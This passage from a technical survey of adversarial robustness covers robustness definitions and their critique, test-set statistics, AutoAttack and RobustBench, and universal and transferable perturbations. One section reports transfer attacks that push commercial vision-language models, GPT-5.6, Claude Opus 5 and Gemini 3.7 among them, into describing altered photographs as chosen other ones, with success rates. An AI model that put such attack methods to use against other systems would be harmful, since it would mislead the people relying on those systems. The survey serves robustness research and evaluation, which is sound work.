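They look for the smallest t for which this is true. The allowed perturbations can include shifts, brightness changes and blacked-out patches, as well as small changes to every pixel. A targeted version rules out only certain mistakes. For example, it may allow a perturbed image of a dog to be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

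This definition gives no guarantee for inputs below the threshold, and one input with a high margin but a small radius can push the threshold very high. In the three-unit network, with the score as the margin and a budget of 0.002, any t above 0.4 works. With a budget of 0.01, t has to be above 1, because the input 0.70 has the network's highest score, 1, but a radius of only 0.005. That threshold excludes every input, including 0.2, which has a radius of 0.505.

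In their 2024 definition, Athavale and colleagues use the network's probability for its top class instead of the margin. If that probability is above a threshold, every input within ε must get the same label. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this too strict and propose a symmetric version that forbids different labels only when both probabilities are above the threshold. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 95% probability of being a dog, and a change within ε makes it answer "cat" with 60%. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the 2024 definition but not the symmetric one, because the probability for "cat" is below the threshold.

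Athavale and colleagues show that the two definitions differ using a classifier whose two scores are x and 0. Its top probability exceeds 75% only when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. Confident inputs with different labels are at least 2.2 apart, so the symmetric condition holds for a budget of 1.5. The older condition fails at this budget because an input just above 1.1 is within 1.5 of −0.4, which has the other label.

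The symmetric guarantee is useful only if the deployed system rejects low-probability answers or sends them to a person. Both versions also hold trivially if no input in the domain reaches the threshold. Athavale and colleagues ran a quick check that found inputs above the threshold for every network they tested except the collision-avoidance one, so they could not rule out that their guarantees for that network held trivially.

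**Adding "no answer".** Leino and colleagues let the classifier decline to label an input. Their condition is that

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, either both get the same label or at least one gets "no answer".

The classifier must therefore give no label to inputs in a strip at least ε wide between any two classes. In the three-unit network, rejecting inputs between 0.705 and 0.715 would be enough, since all other inputs have the same label. Some networks apply such a rule to each input as it arrives.

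This definition allows the classifier to refuse to answer on some inputs. An attacker may still be able to turn a correct answer into a refusal, which matters if the system has to act. A classifier that refuses everything also meets the condition, so the guarantee needs an accompanying measure of how many images still get a correct label. Ideally, according to Leino and colleagues, the classifier would refuse only inputs unlike the real data, but the condition does not require this.

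**Using generated images.** Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, replace the missing description of natural images with a generative model, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. They use one generator G for each class c, and their condition is that

with probability at least 1 − p over the random list z, every z′ within ε of z gives an image G(z′) that the classifier labels c.

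The perturbation changes the random numbers fed to the generator, so it might alter the slant or thickness of a digit instead of adding specks. Unlike the other definitions, which require only a stable label, this one requires the correct label, as long as the generator for class c produces members of class c.

To test that assumption, Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people. Four were unrecognisable or misread, so even a classifier as good as a person would fail on about 4% of generated digits. Measured accuracy also depends on the generator's training data. Two generators trained on separate sets of ordinary digits gave similar results for plain accuracy, but when a generator's training digits included rotated, sheared and shifted copies, one small classifier's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.8%. That classifier scored above 99% on the standard test set.

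The guarantee applies to a share of the generator's images and leaves out any image the generator cannot produce. The generator may well be unable to produce ordinary adversarial examples, which have faint noise spread over the pixels, so a classifier could meet this definition and still fail under a standard attack. The definition is also slow to check. Estimating the probability to within about one percentage point takes 10,000 random lists, each with its own local proof. At a minute per proof, that is a week of computing for one class. Fijalkow and Gupta searched for counterexamples instead, which took less than a minute.

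### A critique of the definitions, and replies

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) used the impossibility argument to argue against the whole practice of robustness testing. They called the usual experiments "misguided" and certification "necessarily futile". In the 2025 conference version, they softened these descriptions to "inconclusive" and "can be ineffective" but kept the argument.

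Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a linear classifier trained on five numbers: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class, and 0.7 and 1 in the other. Training puts the boundary at about 0.6946. All five training points are robust at any budget below 0.0054, so the classifier would pass a robustness test on those points at a budget of, say, 0.005. At the boundary, however, it is not robust at any budget. Every classifier with more than one label has such points, and they conclude that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so".

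They also searched for pairs of close inputs with different labels in five networks. For three of them, a verifier found pairs at l-infinity distances of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001, each in under a minute. For two convolutional networks, it ran out of time after an hour. The experiment shows how easy such pairs are to find, but it is not evidence that these networks are unusually fragile, because such pairs must exist in any useful network. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one grey level, so no two different stored images are that close.

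If a verifier proves that there is no counterexample near a test image, that proof holds even though there are boundary points elsewhere. But such proofs do not show that the classifier as a whole is robust.

Izza and Marques-Silva's argument against certification has a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues call a classifier certifiably robust if one can easily guarantee, for any input, that its prediction is constant "within some set around" that input. This wording allows the set to shrink as an input gets closer to the boundary, but Izza and Marques-Silva read it as requiring one fixed budget for all inputs, which is impossible. If the set can shrink, only inputs exactly on the boundary are a problem, and the procedure of Cohen and colleagues can abstain on those.

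Izza and Marques-Silva also reject several repairs. One limits how much the scores may change, but they object that a small change in score can still switch the class. Another defines robustness over a fixed list of inputs, which they consider pointless because nobody would need a classifier if the inputs were known in advance. A third uses a probability distribution over inputs. They argue that a distribution estimated from a tiny fraction of the domain may be wrong, and that it makes unusual inputs unlikely without ruling them out. They accept that users could exclude some inputs by explicit rules, but leave this for future work.

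The objection to score limits is correct, though they still protect inputs with large margins. The objection to fixed lists does not account for their use as samples. Nobody needs a classifier for the test images themselves, but they can be evidence about similar images. The doubts about distributions matter most when a system receives unusual inputs or an attacker can choose its inputs. If a system's inputs resemble its test data, a guarantee that covers most of those inputs may be enough.

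The impossibility argument does not apply to the confidence-based definitions, which appeared after the first version of the critique. At a boundary point the top two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above one half. A threshold above one half therefore excludes every boundary point, and a network whose scores change continuously with its input can meet such a definition if the perturbation budget is small enough. Networks differ in whether they can do so at a useful budget and with enough inputs above the threshold.

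The critique does apply to certified accuracy, a common way of reporting results. A certified accuracy of 94% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 describes only the 10,000 digits tested. Extending it to untested digits requires a statistical argument that assumes they come from the same distribution.

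## Test sets: what a sample of images shows

Most published robustness figures are percentages of a test set, which combine many single-image results. What we can learn from them depends on how accurately researchers measured each image's radius and how well the tested images represent untested ones.

### Five radii, pooled

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed two statistics for a given budget ε. Adversarial frequency is the probability that a randomly drawn image has a radius of at most ε:

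frequency(ε) = P[r(x) ≤ ε].

Adversarial severity is the average radius among those images:

severity(ε) = E[r(x) | r(x) ≤ ε].

A smaller severity value is worse, because it means that smaller changes are enough. Researchers estimate both statistics from a test set.

Suppose five test images have l-infinity radii of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09, and the network mislabels the fourth image even without a perturbation. At a budget of 0.05:

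- The adversarial frequency is 3/5, or 60%.
- The adversarial severity is (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.023.
- The robust accuracy is 1/5, or 20%, because only the fifth image has both the right label and a radius above 0.05.

Frequency and robust accuracy do not add up to 100% here. Frequency ignores correct labels, so the mislabelled image counts as robust.

The robustness curve starts at 80%, the ordinary accuracy. It drops to 60% at a budget of 0.01, to 40% at 0.02, to 20% at 0.04 and to zero at 0.09. The area under it is 0.032, which is the average radius if the misclassified image is given a radius of zero.

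Severity can get worse when a network improves. If retraining raised the third radius from 0.04 to 0.06 and changed nothing else, frequency would fall to 40%, but severity would worsen from 0.023 to 0.015, because the mildest failure no longer counts towards the average. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as the more important statistic and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

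### Overfitting to one attack

Researchers at the time commonly attacked a network, added the resulting images to its training set, and then ran the same attack again to show that the network had improved. Bastani and colleagues checked such improvements with a different search. They fixed every ReLU in its state at the original image, which limits the search to a region where the network is linear, and used linear programming to find the nearest point in that region where the second-highest class ties with the highest. The search covers only one linear region and one wrong label, so, like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the radius.

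They compared it with the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST. The table gives the estimated adversarial frequency for perturbations of up to 20 grey levels out of 255, before and after two rounds of retraining.

| Network | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on L-BFGS images | 0.99% | 6.97% |
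| Retrained on linear-program images | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Retraining on L-BFGS images reduced the failures by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear program. The network had overfitted to the attack. It misclassified fewer of the images that L-BFGS produces, but its decision boundary had hardly moved away from the digits. Retraining on the linear program's images lowered both estimates of the failures.

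A weak attack can miss nearly all the adversarial examples that a stronger one would find. At the same budget, the fast gradient sign method found one among the 10,000 test digits, while the linear program's rate implies about 700. Retraining a larger CIFAR-10 network on better images reduced its frequency of adversarial examples only from 61.5% to 59.6%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed set of attacks stops designers from choosing one that suits their own defence. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, has become the standard set. Scionis and colleagues list its four attacks:

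- APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a loss that divides one gap between scores by another, so that rescaling the scores has no effect.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary point.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and needs only the scores, not gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail within the budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, eleven defended networks had robust accuracies 2.3 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. One network scored higher than another under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

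RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by robust accuracy at fixed budgets. It starts from AutoAttack's result for each network and lowers it if someone finds a stronger attack. In the April 2026 version, the top CIFAR-10 network for l-infinity changes of 8/255, trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A network with ordinary training had 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The top entry dates from 2024, and Bunzel (2026) found nothing newer among the 98 networks on that list in July, as reported in *VanillaBench*.

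The runner-up is the leading network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which filters out small variations in the network's internal features. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first, but an attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered it to 73.10%. Corrections to other networks' scores are larger. One network from 2021 fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with perturbations made for the network it was based on, and a defence from 2020 fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

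On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the highest robust accuracy Bunzel lists is 62.12%, for a Swin-L transformer with the same MeanSparse operation and 78.80% ordinary accuracy. This figure was measured with AutoAttack alone, and the true one may be lower, since a tailored attack reduced MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points.

Defended networks have become more robust since 2017. The network that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' paper has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, almost 30 points below the leader. But Bunzel compared defended networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the defended ones were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 and 8.5 for ImageNet.

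### Rankings that change with the budget

A leaderboard that uses one budget shows only one point on each network's robustness curve, and the ranking can change at another budget. Suppose network A has radii of 1 and 4 on two images, and network B has radii of 3 and 2. At a budget of 1.5, B is robust on both images and A on only one. At a budget of 3.5, A is robust on one image and B on neither.

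Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank defended networks at ten perturbation budgets and found that the rankings often changed with the budget. For l2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places, and for l-infinity perturbations on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

They instead estimate the whole curve with the combinations of attacks described earlier. They chose these combinations on 17 of their 30 networks and tested them on the other 13, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. The table compares AutoAttack with the largest combinations, which make 12,000 passes through the network per image, on those 13 defended networks. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

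| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new combinations show a clear gain in l2, but AutoAttack remains slightly better in l-infinity at the budget for which people normally use it. The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the new combinations, because Scionis and colleagues scored every curve against the smallest distances found by their own pool of attacks and had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by linear interpolation between ten budgets. The standard-budget comparison favours AutoAttack, because they had optimised the combinations for whole curves.

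The combinations carried over well to new networks. Their average scores on the 17 networks used for selection and on the 13 held-out ones differed by less than 0.4 percentage points. They also work in l0, where AutoAttack has no standard version. The number of passes AutoAttack uses per image depends on the network, ranging from about 200 on networks that fail at once to about 7,000 on the most robust held-out ones. With the combinations, the user can choose 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes.

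Scionis and colleagues rank networks without choosing a budget. They divide the area under a network's curve by the area for an imaginary best network, which has the largest radius that any tested network achieved on each image. In the two-image example, the imaginary network has radii of 3 and 4, which average 3.5. A and B both average 2.5, so both score 0.71. The score gives a single order, but it does not show that A is better against large changes and B against small ones.

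A network's score also depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that scored highest in l-infinity, at 88%, scored 54% in l2 and 26% in l1. The network that scored highest in l1, at 82%, scored 43% in l-infinity.

To save computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, since more passes can only lower the new curve. This shows which network ranks higher under their attacks, but not which is actually more robust.

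### How radii vary from image to image

Exact verification avoids this uncertainty on small networks. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured l-infinity radii for 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training. They used the first 100 training digits and the first 100 test digits, leaving out, for each network, the digits it mislabelled. For each remaining digit, a complete verifier tested perturbation budgets spaced 0.002 apart, two at a time. If the network was robust at the larger budget, the result for the smaller one was not needed. Of 2,301 pairs of digit and network, 61 had a wider gap between the lower and upper bounds on the radius because the verifier ran out of time or memory or otherwise failed.

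Here too, which network looked better depended on the budget. At a budget of 0.012, one network was robust on all the training digits it had labelled correctly, and a second was robust on 93% of its own. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could make it possible to judge a network without testing many images. But a sample of about 100 digits gives little information about very small radii, which matter most to an attacker. Suppose the median radius is 0.04 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. A log-normal distribution then puts 0.8% of images below a radius of 0.012 and about two in a million below 0.004. A sample of 100 is too small to check the second figure. Most of the adversarially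 trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution.

Radii did not differ significantly between training and test digits, which is some evidence that the results extend to new digits from the same source. But an image that is hard to perturb for one network may be easy for another. The rank correlation between two networks' radii on the same test digits averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order.

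### Verifying images in groups

Exact measurement is expensive because the verifier starts again for each image. The program BaVerLy, described in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, shares part of the work:

1. Choose images with the same label that switch similar sets of units on and off.
2. Compute bounds for each image's neighbourhood separately, up to a middle layer of the network.
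3. Join those bounds and try to prove the rest for the whole group at once.
4. If the proof fails, remove the image that seems responsible, verify it alone, and continue with the others.

BaVerLy joins the neighbourhoods in a middle layer because the images themselves are too far apart. The closest pair of MNIST test digits differs by 0.33 in l-infinity, and most digits are much further from their nearest neighbour. In the middle layer, digits with the same label are closer together. Larger groups save more work when the proof succeeds, but the proof is more likely to fail, so the program adjusts the group size as it runs.

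On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, verifying images in groups was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying them one by one, and in the best case it cut the time from 24 hours to six. The results are just as exact, but they still cover only the images in the group.

### The same training with a different seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy, so the accuracies were nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test digits per network, for up to five minutes per digit.

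At an l-infinity budget of 0.007, an average of 54.3% of the digits were certified per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can therefore differ widely in certified robustness, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

Part of this spread comes from the choice of budget. The average share of certified digits fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, about 30 points for each 0.001. A shift of 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level, is therefore enough to account for a difference of 29 points, so the radii may differ much less than the percentages do. A digit also counted as uncertified if the verifier ran out of time, so some networks may have been harder to verify rather than less robust.

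Le and Cao point out that 11 papers on certified robustness report best improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. Their warning is fair, but those papers mostly concern networks trained for certification, at other budgets, where results may vary less between seeds.

Le and Cao also split the 100 digits into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966, so the differences on MNIST came from the networks and not from the choice of digits. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31 at one budget. They conclude that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new ones. With only 50 images in each half, however, chance alone can move a result by about seven points, which is more than the six-point standard deviation between seeds at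 that budget. Telling the two explanations apart would require a larger test set.

### What 10,000 images can support

Suppose n images are independent draws from some distribution, and the network fails on a share p of that distribution. The chance that none of the n images fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a network fails on 0.03% of images from some distribution, the chance that 10,000 independent images from it show no failure is about 5%. So if a test on 10,000 such images finds no failure, the failure rate for that distribution is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. For n images, the limit is roughly 3/n.

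If some sampled images fail, the sample still gives a range for the failure rate across the whole distribution. A certified accuracy of 94% on 10,000 digits has a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way. We can also say with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of the distribution lies closer to the boundary than the closest of 10,000 sampled images. With only the five invented radii, up to 45% of images could have a radius below 0.01 at the same confidence level.

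If the test was an attack, an image counts as a failure only when the attack succeeds, so the 0.03% is an upper bound on how often that attack would succeed on new images. Bounding how often a label-changing perturbation exists requires a proof or certificate for each sampled image.

The network must also be chosen without using the test images. If someone tests 186 networks on the same 10,000 images and picks one without failures, that network is more likely to have passed by luck than if it were the only one tested. The standard correction divides the allowed 5% error by 186, which raises the limit from 0.03% to about 0.08%. Tuning a network on the test images, as Kaulen and colleagues did in line with common practice, also violates this assumption and is harder to correct for.

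Even a sound limit leaves three things open.

A failure rate of 0.03% still allows 300 failures in a million images, and even a lower rate does not rule out a worst case in which a single image has a tiny radius. Random sampling would practically never find even a weak spot as large as an l-infinity neighbourhood of radius 0.1, because it would fill such a tiny part of the input space.

If images from a new camera include more of the kinds on which the network fails, the failure rate rises. The limit from the original sample then helps only if we know something about how the distribution changed. For example, if no kind of image becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can grow at most tenfold, to 0.3%. If the new images include a kind that the old distribution never produced, the sample gives no limit.

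A failure rate describes images drawn at random, but an adversary who can choose the starting image needs only one that fails. If the rate is 0.03%, the adversary can expect to find one after trying a few thousand images, which a computer can do quickly.

### Averages and probabilities called "global"

Some researchers nevertheless use "global robustness" to mean a statistic computed from a sample. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2019), Ruan, Wu and colleagues define it as the average radius over a test set and compute it using the l0 distance.

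The method tries every choice of one pixel, then every choice of two, and so on, each time searching a grid of pixel values for the largest drop in the winning class's score. If no choice of t pixels changes the label, the radius is more than t pixels. To get an upper bound, the method combines the most damaging changes until the label changes, then removes any that weren't needed. The two bounds move closer together as the program runs, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid range. But the work grows quickly with the number of pixels changed, since an MNIST digit has 784 pixels and 306,936 pairs of pixels.

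The result is a guaranteed range for the average radius of the tested images. An average cannot capture the worst case, although Ruan and colleagues write that the measure "aims to capture the worst case local robustness" among a set of inputs. If 9,999 images each have a radius of 20 pixels and one has a radius of 1, the average is still 19.998 pixels. The average also doesn't cover images outside the test set, which a claim about all inputs would have to cover.

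Other methods estimate a probability by sampling perturbations as well as images. gRoMA, a tool published by Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz in 2023, estimates for each class how likely a random perturbation is to produce an adversarial input. It needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle networks too large for a verifier. Levy and colleagues describe the result as global robustness with a bounded statistical error.

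Such a probability helps in judging the risk from random disturbances, such as sensor noise, but it helps little in judging the risk from an attacker, because random changes mostly cancel out. In the earlier linear classifier with 784 weights, whose l-infinity radius is about 0.013, an attacker who can shift each pixel by up to 0.02 can change the label, but random shifts of 0.02 per pixel have less than a one in 10⁶⁹ chance of doing so. A sampling method would give a failure rate of zero for this image.

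## Searches beyond the single image

Researchers have also looked for a single change that causes errors on many images, for changes that carry over from one network to another, and for weaknesses far from any test image.

### One change for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v, within a fixed budget, that changes a network's label for most natural images. Their method starts from v = 0 and goes through a set of images:

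1. Add the current v to the next image. If this changes the label, move on.
2. If it does not, use DeepFool to find a small extra change that takes the altered image across the decision boundary, and add that change to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that is within the budget.

An update for one image can undo an earlier success on another, so the method makes several passes over the images and stops when the perturbation v changes the label for a chosen fraction of them.

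"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, built from 10,000 training images and tested on 50,000 other images. Each perturbation changed colour values by at most 10 of 255 levels, yet it changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the test images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images, or one for every two classes, changed the labels of more than 30% of new images.

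On one network, a universal perturbation whose l2 length was about 4% of the average image's changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same length changed only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the difference to the shape of the decision boundary. They computed a minimal perturbation for each of many images and found that most of these perturbations were close to combinations of a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 main directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images.

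Training on the altered images helped only a little. On one network, it lowered the success rate of a newly built perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2%, but the rate was 80.0% after a second round of training.

An attacker can apply a universal perturbation to a new image without further computation. The result on 50,000 unseen images also supports the statistical claim that most natural photographs of the same kind have an l-infinity radius of at most 10 levels. The result gives no information about the radius of the images that kept their labels, or about inputs unlike the photographs.

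A failure to find a universal perturbation would be weak evidence of robustness. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) defines the worst case as the largest share of a distribution whose labels a single allowed perturbation can change. This share can be much smaller than the share of images whose labels can be changed by perturbations chosen separately for each image. For example, suppose a classifier has one input and a boundary at 0.5, and two images lie at 0.4 and 0.6. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can push either image across the boundary, so robust accuracy is zero. But the images must move in opposite directions, so no single shift changes both labels.

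Banerjee and Singh (2024) point out in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that a precise proof about universal perturbations has to consider several runs of the network together. Separate proofs for each image allow a different perturbation every time, so they understate the network's robustness to a single perturbation applied to all the images.

A single perturbation can push many images at once, each to its own chosen label. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, did this for about 160 images on an ImageNet network, though with changes well above the usual budget of 8/255. He used such results to estimate how many separate class regions surround an image. If a perturbation sent each of n images to one of C labels at random, it would produce all the chosen labels with probability 1/Cⁿ, so a successful one should exist only if there are about Cⁿ regions to try.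 For 100 images and 1,000 labels, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions. The estimate is rough because it treats the labels as independent. Images of random noise were about as easy to attack as photographs, so this weakness is not limited to the neighbourhood of natural images.

### Changes that carry over to other models

A perturbation transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. The universal perturbations transferred fairly well. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a perturbation made for one network and added it to another network's input images, it changed between 39% and 74% of the second network's labels.

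Transfer lets an attacker work without the target's weights, and even without sending the target any trial images. A successful transfer is as conclusive as any other successful attack, but a failed one is even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed direct attack, because the search never used the target.

In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues combined transfer with universal perturbations. They attacked CLIP encoders, which turn images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. An image gets the label whose description matches it most closely. They built one perturbation of at most 12 levels using a pool of 64 encoders, and tested it on nine encoders outside the pool and eight image collections. On average, the encoders lost 75.6% of their original accuracy, compared with 48.4% for a perturbation built on a single encoder.

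Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, process those images with a CLIP encoder. The same perturbation lowered a standard caption-quality score by 29% to 64% on four open models, although Huang and colleagues had not built it to affect captions.

### Current vision-language models

Commercial vision-language models have the same kind of weakness. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used open models to alter 1,000 photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16 levels, so that each photograph would pass for a different, chosen one. In August 2026 the researchers asked five commercial models to describe the altered photographs. Another language model compared each description with the same commercial model's description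 of the chosen photograph and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a success.

| Model | Descriptions that matched the chosen photograph |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, the average success rate was 86%. Cleaning the images first, for example by compressing or blurring them, lowered it to 69%.

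Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 93% on commercial models that they did not query while making the images. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small GPT-5 models withstood transferred perturbations better than small GPT-4.1 models did.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. With a similarity threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the strongest attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on only 3% to 15% of images, depending on the model. But a strict threshold understates the damage, because a description can be wrong without matching the chosen photograph. A model that writes free text has no exact robustness radius until somebody decides how different two descriptions must be to count as a change.

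These models also make mistakes on images that nobody has attacked. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of ordinary distortion to the images in multiple-choice questions for open models. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average, and some resampling and stretching lowered it by up to 34 points. Distortions that looked more severe did not reliably lower accuracy more.

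### Pairs of close inputs anywhere

All these attacks start from a given image and stay close to it. Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, instead searched the whole range of pixel values for any two inputs within ε of each other that the network labels differently. This search doesn't require knowing the correct label of either input.

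The search starts from an image and a slightly noisy copy. It holds the first input fixed and moves the second with an ordinary attack, such as PGD, to make the network's outputs for the two differ as much as possible while keeping the inputs within ε of each other. It then holds the second fixed and moves the first. Over 100 rounds, the pair can move far from its starting point. A second version adds random jumps to help the search leave a local maximum.

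Hu and colleagues trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an extra class, "meaningless", for images of random noise. The perturbation budgets were 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005, or just over one grey level, for CIFAR-10. The table compares ordinary PGD, which keeps the original image fixed, with the pair search, which also uses PGD.

| Network | PGD, from test images | Pair search, from test images | PGD, from noise | Pair search, from noise |
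|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 29.6% | 99.9% | 49.4% | 100% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.9% | 99.5% | 0% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 43.9% | 99.7% | 0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 21.2% | 98.3% | 0% | 95.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives little or no protection against their attack. But each pair-search figure covers 10,000 pairs from only 100 starting images, with 100 rounds each, so it is not a share of the input space. Each round continues from the one before, which lets a search that has reached the decision boundary keep adding successes there. As explained earlier, every useful classifier has such pairs, so no training method could remove them all.

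The size of the jump between the two inputs is more informative. Hu and colleagues report the average loss, which is high when the network gives one input a low probability of having the other's label. In searches that started from CIFAR-10 test images, the average was 11.3 for the ordinary network and 4.8 for the adversarially trained one. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, those averages correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 120. The output of both networks therefore changes much more between the two inputs than it would if the two labels were nearly tied, though adversarial training did make the jumps smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the average loss only from 10.2 to 8.6 in searches from test images, and raised it from 6.6 to 12.1 in searches from noise.

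Some searches on MNIST ended at two nearly identical images that a person might read as the same digit, such as an 8, although the search had started from something else. The network labeled the two images differently, so it made a real error on at least one of them, far from the starting image. Hu and colleagues do not count how many of their pairs are of this kind.

### Inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class

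Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs to which a network gives a particular class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class.

To sample this set, they started from an image of random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They followed the gradient to raise the probability of the class, clipped any pixel value that left the allowed range to the nearest limit, and stopped when the probability passed 90%. They collected up to a million such images per class and estimated the dimension of the collection in two ways.

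**The participation ratio** measures in how many directions the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' main directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by dividing each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds a value μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ, so a typical ratio is about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. In high dimensions, the estimate is too low unless the number of samples is extremely large, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the networks' values as lower bounds.

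| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Real ImageNet images of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

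A CLIP encoder gave similar results to the standard ImageNet network, with a participation ratio above 135,000. The ratio was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. The samples from the standard networks and from CLIP look like noise to a person.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of inputs that count as "cat" extends in almost every direction, it fills so much of the input space that every image, including every picture of a dog, is close to it. They support the argument with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random input to the ellipsoid is about

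(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

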